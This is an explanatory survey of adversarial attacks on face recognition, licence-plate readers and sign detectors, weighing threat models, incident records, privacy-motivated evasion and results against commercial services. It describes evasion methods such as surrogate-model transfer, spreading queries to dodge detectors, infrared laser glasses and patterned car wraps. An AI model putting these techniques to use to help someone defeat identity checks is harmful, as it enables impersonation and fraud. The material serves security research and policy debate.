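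Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest in which participants had to modify ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for each attempt. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they made. The winning pair needed 320 queries, but they took all 42 days and relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. A participant working alone needed 608 queries and 12 days. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with a program and little human effort.

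Academic papers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it uses. The winners used the fewest queries, but their method took far more labour than the solo entrant's. The result also supports sceptics less than it might seem to, because the winners had planned to build a surrogate model and dropped the idea when it would have taken too many queries under the contest's rules. A criminal who can query a system freely doesn't have that reason to avoid automation.

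In an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not the optimisation. This explains why criminals might ignore a method that researchers can run on a laptop, but the barrier falls as software engineering gets cheaper.

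The position still has supporters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this claim and adds no new search for such attacks.

### How much access outsiders have

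Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system that would allow a white-box attack by an outsider, with access to both the model and its inputs. Without the requirement of access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%. The researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the minimum that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

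| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |
| No answer | 19% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. Few companies set their query limit at the number that most of the attacks needed. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries works on any system that allows at least that many or has no limit, and these make up a large minority of the systems in the survey, about 24%.

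The survey covers AI in general, and only about 9% of the respondents' companies were carmakers or their suppliers. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 values, far fewer than the 37,632 in a small colour image of a face. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about.

Kevin Eykholt led the original experiment with stickers on stop signs. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors argue that reviewers of such research expect defences to be nearly perfect but let attacks begin with access that would be very hard to get. They discuss a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records, in which the imagined attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model's parameters. Clinical staff would not normally have these, and technical staff who could help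 them could also bypass the model entirely.

The same reasoning applies to face recognition. An intruder who can copy a company's model may also be able to add a face to the company's database, which is easier than designing glasses that fool the model. Attackers who use a public model as a surrogate don't have to break in, so the argument doesn't cover them.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

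Even a real threat may not justify the most direct defence, which is to train a robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set out the trade-off in a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

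z = A · p

If an ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Current robust models lose much more. Bunzel measured an average loss of 8.5 percentage points on everyday photographs. If the ordinary model is right 90% of the time, a robust model with that loss would be worthwhile only if attacks made up at least about 9.4% of all inputs.

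The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal. As Raff and colleagues note, a bank may recover money from an ordinary mistaken loan, but not from a thief who has moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give

k · p · (A − z) = (1 − p) · z

With k at 100, the break-even share in the example falls from 9.4% to about 0.1%, or one input in a thousand. Both figures are too favourable to robust models, because real ones still fail under many attacks and cost more to train.

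Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures for most companies, such as restricting who can use a model and checking some of its decisions by hand. One of their examples is a printed sticker worn on a hat to prevent face recognition. A human operator could crop the sticker out of the picture, and any guard who saw it would know that the wearer had something to hide. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. These groups include many users and vendors of face recognition. They also expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in.

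### Crimes, protests and demonstrations

Many recorded cases come from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It includes both crimes and tests by researchers. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mainly from ATLAS, and found that events described as "real-world" often involved no malicious attacker. The cases below include several of those eight and some more recent ones.

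| Case | Type | Method | Computed adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax invoices, 2018 | Crime | Animated photographs, fed in past a phone's camera | No |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Crime | Blurred, cropped or missing logos, among other tricks | No sign of one |
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2023 | Protest | Traffic cones on the bonnet | No |
| Clearview AI face recognition | Researchers' discovery | Source code and credentials left exposed online | No |
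| Cylance antivirus | Researchers' test | Text from the product's list of trusted files, added to malware | No |
| Proofpoint email filter | Researchers' test | Emails designed on a surrogate model | Yes |
| Kaspersky malware detector | Company's own test | Files designed on a surrogate model | Yes |
| Bank account, reported 2026 | Security vendor's demonstration | AI-generated face | No |
| London station watchlist, reported 2026 | Security vendor's demonstration | Live face swap in the video feed | No |

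Researchers, not criminals, carried out the two attacks that did use computed adversarial examples. Both targeted software that reads emails or program files, so no camera was involved.

The Chinese tax fraud is the clearest example of a crime against a face recognition system. Two people obtained high-definition photographs of other people and animated them with a deepfake app, so that the faces seemed to respond as a live person would. They used a modified phone that bypassed its own camera to feed the videos into the tax system's identity check. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues describe a shell company that issued false tax invoices, whereas Raff and colleagues say the attackers used stolen identities to invoice the government and obtained $77 million. If $77 million is the face value of the invoices, the pair probably earned much less.

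The face model probably identified the pictured people correctly, but the liveness check failed. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues call the method closer to brute force but still count it as a real case of evasion, and they note that the app seems to have allowed unlimited attempts. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, and neither that nor a limit on attempts would involve a more robust model.

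The case supports the sceptics' view that real attackers use simpler methods, since the criminals evidently did not need a computed adversarial example to benefit. But it also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. A phone that bypasses its camera and submits chosen images can deliver a computed example with every pixel intact, and criminals already had that route in 2018.

In the San Francisco protest in the summer of 2023, activists who opposed driverless taxis placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which then stayed where they were until somebody removed the cone. Stopping is a reasonable response to an unexplained object on the bonnet, and it was what the protesters wanted, so the protest did not depend on a recognition error. This illustrates Gilmer and colleagues' point that an attacker with an easier route has no reason to cause a labelling error.

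The most recent cases come from Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET. Ahead of a conference talk in March 2026, ESET's publication WeLiveSecurity described three of his demonstrations. In one, Moore wore modified smart glasses that matched the faces of passers-by to online profiles within seconds. This demonstration misused working face recognition and did not involve fooling a model.

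In another demonstration, Moore used AI and freely available software to make a fictitious face, which a bank's identity check accepted as a real customer. He opened an account, closed it and informed the bank, which has since blocked the method. Of the three demonstrations, this is the most relevant to ordinary fraud. Moore did not need to know anything about the bank's face model, because a new customer's face only has to look real and match the accompanying documents.

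Moore also added himself to a face recognition watchlist at a busy London station and walked through the monitored area while software replaced his face with Tom Cruise's in the camera feed. The system never flagged him. Because the swap took place in the video, a wanted person could not copy it just by walking past a camera. They would need control of the feed, and someone with that access could also replay old footage.

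A company that sells security products ran and published these tests. Its account leaves out the names of the bank and the face recognition products, and the number of failed attempts. It shows that these attacks can work on systems in use, but not how often they work.

### Attacks that nobody reports

Recorded incidents fit the sceptics' prediction, but how strongly they support it depends on whether a computed attack would have been recorded. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In a 2023 talk on the same work, they said that they had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also addressed whether real attackers compute gradients, writing on one slide, "We cannot prove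 it (yet)".

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. Someone therefore has to notice an attack before it can appear there. Successful impersonation looks like an ordinary login. Successful dodging is even harder to notice, because the system records no match, as it does for every stranger who walks by. A company that discovers an attack has little reason to publicise it, since the news could embarrass the company and encourage imitators.

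Some simple arithmetic helps to show what silence can rule out. If each attack has a chance q of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that N attacks produce no report is

(1 − q)^N

If half of all attacks became public, there would be only about a 3% chance that five attacks all went unreported, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that attacks are rare. If only 1% became public, there would be a 37% chance that 100 attacks all went unreported, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence.

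The value of q probably differs greatly between cars and faces. If a driverless car ran a stop sign and hit someone, investigators would examine the junction and might well find the stickers still on the sign. A bank may learn of an impersonation when the victim complains, but may never find out how the thief passed the face check. Dodging a surveillance camera leaves no victim to complain. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that altered signs have not caused serious crashes, weaker evidence about impersonation, and almost no evidence about dodging.

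Practitioners don't seem to know how visible attacks would be. Grosse and colleagues asked them to rate visibility from 1 to 100, and the answers were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers could not use them. Their paper also cites an earlier survey in which some practitioners reported evasion attacks, though those attacks did not necessarily involve gradients.

Sceptics can answer that other criminals also benefit from secrecy, yet the tax fraud still came to light. If computed attacks were as common as face swaps and as likely to surface, some should have surfaced by now. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that investigators would recognise a computed attack. Face swaps and the software used to make them are familiar, but a slightly altered photograph may look like a poor-quality picture that happened to match the wrong person.

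### Records that would reveal an attack

An operator could settle much of this by keeping better records. The most useful record is the image the model received, stored with the similarity score, the threshold, the model version and whether the image came from a verified camera. An investigator could then run the image through a different face model, or shift the crop by half a pixel. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, a half-pixel shift sharply reduced the success of a standard attack. An ordinary photograph should keep nearly the same score, so a large drop would be a reason to investigate further. An attacker who had prepared for such shifts could still pass this check. Stored face images are also a privacy risk, so an operator would need to limit who can see them and how long they are kept.

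Random audits would avoid the blind spot in the phishing study. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand, which puts a statistical upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If reviewers examined 3,000 randomly chosen logins and found no impostor, the operator could be 95% confident that impostors made up less than 0.1% of them. Audits suit adversarial-example impersonation particularly well because a person can usually see that the altered face is somebody else's. They would not catch a good face swap, and they would miss attacks rarer than the upper limit.

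Query logs could reveal attackers who probe a system before they succeed, but not transfer attacks, which don't require such probing. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues ran a score-based attack 100 times on a small image classifier. Without a detector, the attack always succeeded, after an average of 63 queries. The queries closely resembled one another, and a detector that compared each new query with the previous 50 caught the attacker in 76 of the 100 runs. The researchers also found that an attacker could escape by inserting enough harmless queries to push the earlier attack queries out of the detector's memory, though extra queries take time or money, and the attacker can lose an account for each flagged query. An attacker can also escape by spreading the queries over several accounts, unless the operator compares queries across users.

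For cars, the map provides an independent check on the sign detector. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the detector misses it on several trips, the operator can save the camera frames and send someone to photograph the sign. This would also find signs that are knocked over or hidden by branches, which are probably much more common than signs with adversarial stickers.

Incident databases would need to record whether the image was shown to the camera or bypassed it, which component failed, and whether anyone kept the file. A report that "a deepfake fooled a face check" leaves all three open. With these details, an analyst could in many cases tell a computed adversarial example from a simpler attack and begin to count both.

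## The case that attacks can protect people under surveillance

A bank could use records like these to trace an impostor, but a government could also use them to trace a demonstrator who had hidden from its cameras. Some privacy advocates and researchers argue that a person may be right to evade a system that watches them without consent, and that a defence that prevents this can do harm. People who warn about adversarial attacks and people who doubt their importance mostly assume instead that whoever fools the system is in the wrong.

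### Whose security a defence protects

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, start from the observation that police forces, employers and landlords deploy face recognition, while the people in front of the camera seldom have a say. A disguise may be one of the few ways those people have left to refuse it. Even to opt out of Clearview AI's face search engine, which was built from pictures on the public web, people had to send the company an image of their government identification.

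The software cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so an engineer who makes it robust to masks exposes both and gives the operator more power over everyone the system watches. This is easy to miss because, in security, anyone who interferes with a system is usually called an attacker. Albert and colleagues point to a 2019 programme in which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted machine learning that was "incapable of being deceived" but did not specify who might be deceiving it.

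Albert and colleagues also describe a hypothetical arms race that could make surveillance more invasive. Protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts software that recognises covered faces. The protesters try patterned clothing and then patterned glasses, and the state eventually switches to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues concede that this may seem far-fetched.

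The obvious objection is that if the software can't distinguish a protester from a robber, a tool for evading it would help both. The American company Flock Safety runs a network of roadside cameras that record the number plates and appearance of passing cars for the police. According to Hays Post's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026), police credit the network with helping to find missing people and violent suspects. Anything that hides a protester's car from these cameras could also hide a kidnapper's.

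This reply rebuts only part of the argument. Hardening a surveillance system does shift power towards its operator, but that doesn't mean the system should stay vulnerable. Whether it should depends on who would evade it and how much they would gain, and fugitives and protesters differ on these points in at least two ways.

A conspicuous pattern that fools a camera still attracts the attention of any officer nearby. This is a serious problem for a fugitive, but less of one for someone who has done nothing wrong and only objects to automatic tracking.

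Fugitives also need to succeed nearly every time. Suppose a pattern beats each camera 90% of the time, independently, and a driver passes 20 cameras. The chance of getting past all of them is only about 12%, too low for a kidnapper to rely on. But the driver leaves an average of 2 sightings instead of 20, which helps someone who doesn't want the police to have a detailed record of their week. Conspicuous, unreliable tools are therefore more useful to protesters than to fugitives. An invisible tool that almost always worked would help fugitives far more.

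The argument also applies much better to dodging than to impersonation. A protester who dodges a street camera takes nothing from anyone else, but someone who impersonates a bank customer can steal that customer's money. A bank can protect its customers with liveness checks and limits on attempts, neither of which helps anyone search a crowd. If the bank instead demands a more robust face model, the vendor may sell the same model to the police.

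An inaccurate system can also hurt the people it watches. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites a Californian police department's 2024 analysis, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent. The share could be that high even if the cameras misread few plates. If one passing car in 10,000 is wanted and the cameras catch every one, false alerts on about 2.4 cars in 10,000 would be enough. But each false alert can lead police to stop an innocent driver, who would benefit from a more accurate plate reader.

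Albert and colleagues want vendors to investigate their customers' human rights records and to refuse to harden a system against protesters for an authoritarian government, but they don't ask engineers to stop working on defences. They admit that voluntary rules of this kind have had limited success in restraining the spyware industry.

### Disguises tested on live video

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wearable disguises work. Six product designers came up with 120 ideas for things a person could wear to avoid recognition, without discussing how the software worked. The researchers tried 50 of them on themselves against DeepFace, a free face recognition package, and 19 defeated every configuration they tested. All 19 hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks that covered only the mouth and chin failed, as did most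 makeup.

From these, the team developed seven disguises: three patterned snoods (tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face), a pair of safety goggles, glasses that shone light at the camera, a straw hat with white lights under the brim, and a cap that threw moving colours onto the face. In a first trial, 14 people walked through a hall, a corridor and a mock access gate. The software did best at the gate, where the camera faced people directly, so the team ran the main trial there with 39 people.

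Each participant walked towards the camera once barefaced and ten times in disguise, with the lights both on and off. The software compared two video frames per second with a database of one portrait per participant and returned the most frequent match. The team ran every recording through 54 combinations of face detector, recognition model and distance measure.

The table shows how often the software identified the right person among the 22 white participants. The "best result" columns use the combination that did best against each disguise. This overstates the software's accuracy in practice, because a real operator has to choose one combination in advance. The last two columns use a single newer model, QMagFace.

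| Disguise | Older models, best result | Newer models, best result | QMagFace, 39 people in database | QMagFace, about 3,000 people in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Straw hat, lights on | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

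The older models were those available in December 2022. When the team tested the newer models on the same recordings in January 2024, the snoods lost most of their effect. An operator who had kept the footage could therefore have identified many of the wearers a year later. The result also makes the start of the arms race in Albert and colleagues' scenario more plausible, though QMagFace's developers were trying to handle poor images in general and may not have had protesters in mind.

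When the team added about 3,000 strangers to the database, the disguises recovered much of their effect because the software had more people to confuse the wearer with. Bare faces were still easy to recognise. But the study counted only the software's top answer, so an investigator who reads down a ranked list might still find the wearer in second or third place.

The results for other participants were broadly similar with the older models. The lined snood cut the best result to 33% for the nine brown participants and 25% for the eight black participants. For black participants, the best result was 75% with the straw hat's lights on and 88% with bare faces, a difference of one person. These figures don't support Petrelli and colleagues' claim that the lights made black participants easier to recognise.

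A disguise can also shift suspicion onto somebody else. With the older models, the software misidentified white participants as one bearded Indian man 55 times when their faces were bare and about 950 times when they wore disguises. There were ten disguised walks for every bare-faced one, so the rate per walk rose by roughly 70%. If the software had been searching a police watchlist, the extra matches would have wrongly indicated that this man was there.

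None of these disguises used a pattern computed to fool a model. Other researchers had succeeded with computed makeup, face projections and printed masks, whereas several similar mock-ups failed in this study. Petrelli and colleagues infer that the computation mattered more than the type of disguise. They also weakened some of their designs to make them more comfortable. For example, glasses with ultraviolet lights had worked very well in the laboratory, but the wires and battery were too bulky for volunteers, who wore a version with visible light instead. To protect the participants' privacy, the team used only open-source software on its own computer, so the study provides little evidence of how the disguises would perform against a commercial product.

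### Photographs that outlast their protection

A disguise does not affect the photographs that a search engine like Clearview's collects, so cloaking tools alter each picture before its owner posts it. The best-known early tool is Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020. It makes small changes to the pixels that move the photograph's embedding towards that of a different person. In their tests, it defeated the face recognition services that Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ then offered.

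Fawkes corrupts the database, so its user doesn't have to wear anything in the street. Suppose a company enrols Alice from cloaked photographs and uses a match threshold of 0.35. A clear picture of her from a street camera might score only 0.15 against her entry, and the search would miss her. But if a friend has posted one uncloaked picture of Alice, the street picture might score 0.75 against that, and the search would find her. (These scores are invented.)

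Newer cloaking methods, such as Flux-Guard (2026), use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. These methods generally steer the steps so that the result still looks like Alice to her friends but has a different embedding. The change can appear as plausible shading or skin texture, whereas Fawkes added a faint pattern to the pixels. This should look more natural and survive compression better, but it still has to be tested with face alignment, a step that Parlayıcı and colleagues found missing from most tests of earlier protection methods.

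The most serious objection to cloaking is that people have to choose a cloak when they post a picture and can't change the copies others have already saved, while a company can keep its copy and wait for a better model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues raised this objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) and showed that newer models did defeat older cloaks. They also showed that a company can download a public cloaking tool, apply it to its own photographs and train a model to recognize faces despite the cloaking.

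Whenever the company installs a new face model, it has to recompute the embedding of every stored photograph, so any routine upgrade could defeat old cloaks, even if the company has no interest in Alice. Cloaking may still be useful to someone who needs protection for a few weeks, such as a photographer who posts pictures of a demonstration, but it's a poor choice for someone who will still be in danger in ten years.

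A pattern on clothing has the advantage that its wearer can replace it tomorrow, although the footage of yesterday's pattern remains.

### A patterned car and a police camera

American drivers have particular reasons to want such a pattern. Flock has more than 120,000 plate readers, according to Marlow (2026) in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Marlow works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against them. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) describes an internal investigation in Ohio that found a police officer had used the technology more than 40 times to track a former partner.

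Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City, began a project called noRecognition after he felt uneasy about cameras at a protest he wanted to attend. He trained a model to paint patterns, test them against object detectors and adjust them whenever a detector still found the object. According to TechSpot, he had run about 31 million such tests and said that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried, though not with a single pattern. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, he says that he is still looking for one pattern that works across many models at once. This limits the protection a patterned hoodie can offer, because the buyer usually won't know which model a given camera runs.

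In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. According to the first reports, the camera filmed the car but its software logged nothing. Swearingen told reporters that the test had proved the method effective.

Donut Media's video, released some weeks later, showed weaker results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the wrap had to bring it below that. The camera still detected the car when its bodywork was covered, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The software apparently also used other cues, such as the wheels and the car's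 heat. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

The test still has some value because it measured whether a commercial camera recorded a car. But the team tested only one car and one camera, and the published accounts don't give the number of passes or their speeds. They also don't mention a run with plain vinyl over the bodywork and windows. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the computed pattern and how much from covering the windows.

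Even a wrap that worked might backfire. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* notes that Flock says its system can also identify a car by its make, colour, damage and decals. If a single camera did detect the wrapped Yaris, the police would have an unusually easy car to search for. The article also mentions a less conspicuous approach by the journalist Benn Jordan, a clear number-plate sticker that people can read through but that disrupts plate-reading software.

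The coverage of the test includes no response from Flock. Within a week of the conference, the company announced changes to its platform, including a compulsory audit tool that locks out police users whose searches look abnormal. These changes are unrelated to the wrap, and Hays Post presents them as a response to privacy complaints and police misuse.

Cluley (2026) points out in *An "invisible" car?* that obscuring a number plate is illegal, which is why the wrap left the plate uncovered. Florida also bans any material on or around a plate that interferes with recording it, and this could cover a clear sticker. The law on bodywork is less clear, and Cluley considers it an open question whether a wrap designed to fool cameras might itself become an offence. Most states also limit how dark a car's front side windows may be, so the version that fooled the camera would be hard to drive legally.

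Most states have separate laws against damaging or interfering with surveillance cameras. In Louisiana, for example, tampering with one can bring up to two years in jail and a $2,000 fine, according to FindLaw. A wrapped car doesn't touch the camera, so a prosecutor would probably have to read such a law broadly to cover it.

### Four questions that divide the three views

Some people fear these attacks, some think criminals have easier methods, and some want to use the attacks for protection. Their disagreement is partly about values, but much of the rest concerns four questions that evidence can help answer.

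1. **Do the attacks work on commercial products?** The warnings and the hopes for protection both depend on this. If patterns that fool research models usually fail on products, a bank has less to fear and a protester has less to hope for. The Flock test is a single data point on hiding a car, and impersonation tests on commercial face services provide more evidence.

2. **What can an outsider do with the access a product allows?** Swearingen could run 31 million tests because he had the detectors on his own machines. A bank's login page might block him after ten attempts. Sceptics expect such limits to stop most attackers, while those who fear the attacks expect surrogate models to get around them.

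3. **Do errors in perception change what a car does?** Advocates of protective evasion have little at stake here, since a car that misses a stop sign protects no one. The dispute is between people who infer danger from a fooled detector and people who expect tracking, maps and other sensors to correct the error.

4. **Whom does publication help?** A published attack can teach criminals, protesters and vendors at the same time. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private because he expects camera companies to train against them, which assumes that publication would help the defender most. Researchers who fear misuse worry that it helps the attacker, and the impact statements in their papers are one record of how they weigh this.

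## Whether published attacks work on commercial face recognition

Published attacks have fooled several commercial face matching services, and one team's 3D-printed face pieces also fooled complete products that check for a live person. Success rates vary widely, and a pattern that works well on research models often does much worse on a product. Most of the attacks here are transfer attacks, which are designed without using the product's outputs.

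### Why one model's errors carry over to another

Developers train face models on similar photographs to do the same job, so the models learn partly the same features. A change around the eyes that raises a face's similarity score to Bob in one model will often do the same in another. But a pattern computed on a surrogate also exploits quirks specific to that model, and this part of the pattern doesn't help against a different target.

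Using several surrogates reduces the waste. Treat each model's gradient as the sum of a part that all models share and a private part of equal length, and assume that the private parts are unrelated. When the attacker averages the gradients of K surrogates, the shared part remains and the private parts partly cancel. For a small change of fixed overall size, the effect on an unseen model is proportional to the cosine between the attacker's average gradient and that model's own:

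cosine = 1 / √(2 · (1 + 1/K))

One surrogate gives 0.50 and six give 0.65. No number of surrogates gives more than 0.71, because the target's private part stays unknown.

Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022), in *ReFace*, measured on real models the benefit of building an attack on several models instead of one. They trained a neural network to produce dodging alterations, which stop a system from recognizing the person in a photograph, without computing gradients for each new picture. One target, an Inception model, picked the right person out of 100 in 78.5% of trials with unaltered photographs. Alterations built on a single ResNet model cut this to 43.5%. Alterations built on six ResNet models cut it to 5.3%, although the six differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

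When a black-box attacker chooses a surrogate model, accurate knowledge of the target's architecture helps much more than knowledge of its training data, according to *FaceSec* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition. A vendor that trains a well-known architecture on private photographs is therefore hiding the information that would help an attacker less.

### Cropping, resizing and compression

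The pattern also has to work after software has prepared the picture for the network. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* isolates this effect by giving attacker and target the same face model, ArcFace, and varying only the preparation. The researchers ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. Nearly every attack succeeded when both sides used the same face detector, but the success rate fell by as much as 78 percentage points, to 22%, when the detectors differed.

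The size of the drop depended on how differently the two detectors cropped the face. The LowKey attack kept a 99% success rate when the attacker used a detector called MTCNN and the target used RetinaFace, which crops in much the same way. The rate fell to 66% when the target used the detector in the OpenCV software library, because a different crop, like a different alignment, shifts the pattern out of place. When the researchers ran MTCNN again on pictures already altered for it, the alteration itself moved the box around the face slightly. The average similarity between a clean photograph and its LowKey copy then rose from −0.58 to −0.30, which is still far from a match.

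The choice of resizing method made little difference, but these attacks already included a resizing step in their calculations. The study used only aligned photographs and did not test compression. Alignment more than halved the success of a standard attack in the tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues. JPEG compression rounds off the finest detail in small blocks of the picture, and a faint pattern carries much of its signal in that detail. Compression should do less harm to the broad shapes and strong colours of a printed patch.

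Attackers can prepare for an unknown detector by averaging over several others, much as expectation over transformation averages over views. This raised LowKey's success against the OpenCV detector from 66% to 90%. But the detectors used for averaging came from the same software library as the ones tested, so a vendor's private detector would probably be harder to beat.

### Tests on research models

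Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues computed attacks on a public ArcFace model and ran them against models that competition entrants had built to resist them (*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, 2025). The final test contained 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts, all using image files. The table gives attack success rates for the two best entries.

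| Attack | Goal | Winning entry | Second-placed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack averaged over image sizes | Impersonation | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| Gradient attack averaged over image sizes | Dodging | 14.0% | 20.8% |
| Gradient attack concentrated in patches | Impersonation | 19.8% | 13.9% |
| Gradient attack concentrated in patches | Dodging | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Grid of black lines | Dodging | 71.1% | 73.2% |
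| Corruption of the most important bit of each pixel value | Dodging | 81.8% | 99.95% |

The winners blurred every picture before recognition, which removed much of the faint computed noise. The black grid and the corrupted pixels did the most damage, and neither requires a gradient. This fits the sceptics' view that crude methods are often enough, though both are easy to see and only prevent a match. Impersonation is harder than dodging because the attacker has to reach a small region around one other person's embedding, rather than just leave the region around their own.

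These rates don't translate directly to a bank or a phone, because the winning model made too many errors on clean pictures for a bank to protect accounts with it. Its equal error rate was 4.11%, which means that at one threshold it wrongly accepted about one stranger in 24 and wrongly rejected the right person equally often.

In physical tests, the wearer's movement and the lighting add variation. Ten people wore the printed forehead patch from *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, which was meant to keep them from being recognized (dodging). They walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, for 60 seconds at a time. ArcFace, whose scores had guided the patch's design, misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which had not been used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

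A control experiment on image files showed that the attack transferred so well to FaceNet largely because FaceNet is easily confused by a strange forehead. The researchers pasted a piece of somebody else's forehead onto each face, with no optimisation. This defeated FaceNet 68.2% of the time, against 86.4% for the computed patch, so the computation added only about 18 percentage points. On ArcFace, the pasted forehead worked 5.7% of the time and the computed patch 80.7%. The researchers did not test a commercial system.

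Other attacks use light. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) described preliminary tests with 50 people against two open-source systems and one commercial one, using a projector to cast computed patterns onto the attacker's face. A projector is hard to hide, but in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a small infrared laser into a pair of glasses and aimed it at the camera. Colour cameras respond to some infrared light that people cannot see, so the camera records rings and a blur that a bystander would not notice.

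Trial and error with this laser mostly failed. Fifteen attackers tried 190 power settings against each of five targets, and at best 0.77% of the combinations produced the intended impersonation. For two of the targets, no attacker succeeded at any setting. The team then simulated the laser's effect on the face model and used the results to choose the best attacker for each target and a narrow range of settings. They report success rates of around 80% within about eight seconds using this guidance. The strongest form of the method requires the model's parameters, the enrolled faces and a pool of attackers to choose from.

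Wang, Liu and colleagues also report success against commercial face models without that inside knowledge. They ran all their experiments in a laboratory that imitated a real installation, and they assume that no guard is watching and that the wearer stands within about 60 centimetres of the camera. Those conditions would fit a phone or an unattended door, but not a street camera.

### Commercial matching services

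The clearest dodging results on commercial services come from Hussain and colleagues, who used ten research models to alter photographs and then submitted them to Amazon's and Microsoft's services. No pixel value changed by more than 3% of the full brightness range. They used 1,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person twice, and a match threshold of 0.5 on each service.

| Service and task | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
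|---|---|---|
| Amazon, recognising two pictures of one person | 91.0% | 30.2% |
| Microsoft, recognising two pictures of one person | 83.0% | 2.1% |
| Amazon, ranking the right person first out of 500 | 82.0% | 16.4% |

The reported accuracy of Microsoft's service fell from 91% to 50.1% under attack. This understates the effect because half of the pairs showed different people, and the service gets those right whenever it reports no match. It almost always failed to match the pairs showing the same person, which are the ones that matter for dodging.

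Hussain and colleagues describe 0.5 as the default threshold on both services, whereas Kim and colleagues give 0.8 for Amazon's face comparison. Any score below 0.5 is also below 0.8, so dodging attacks would have succeeded at least as often at the stricter setting. That setting would also have rejected more of the unaltered pairs.

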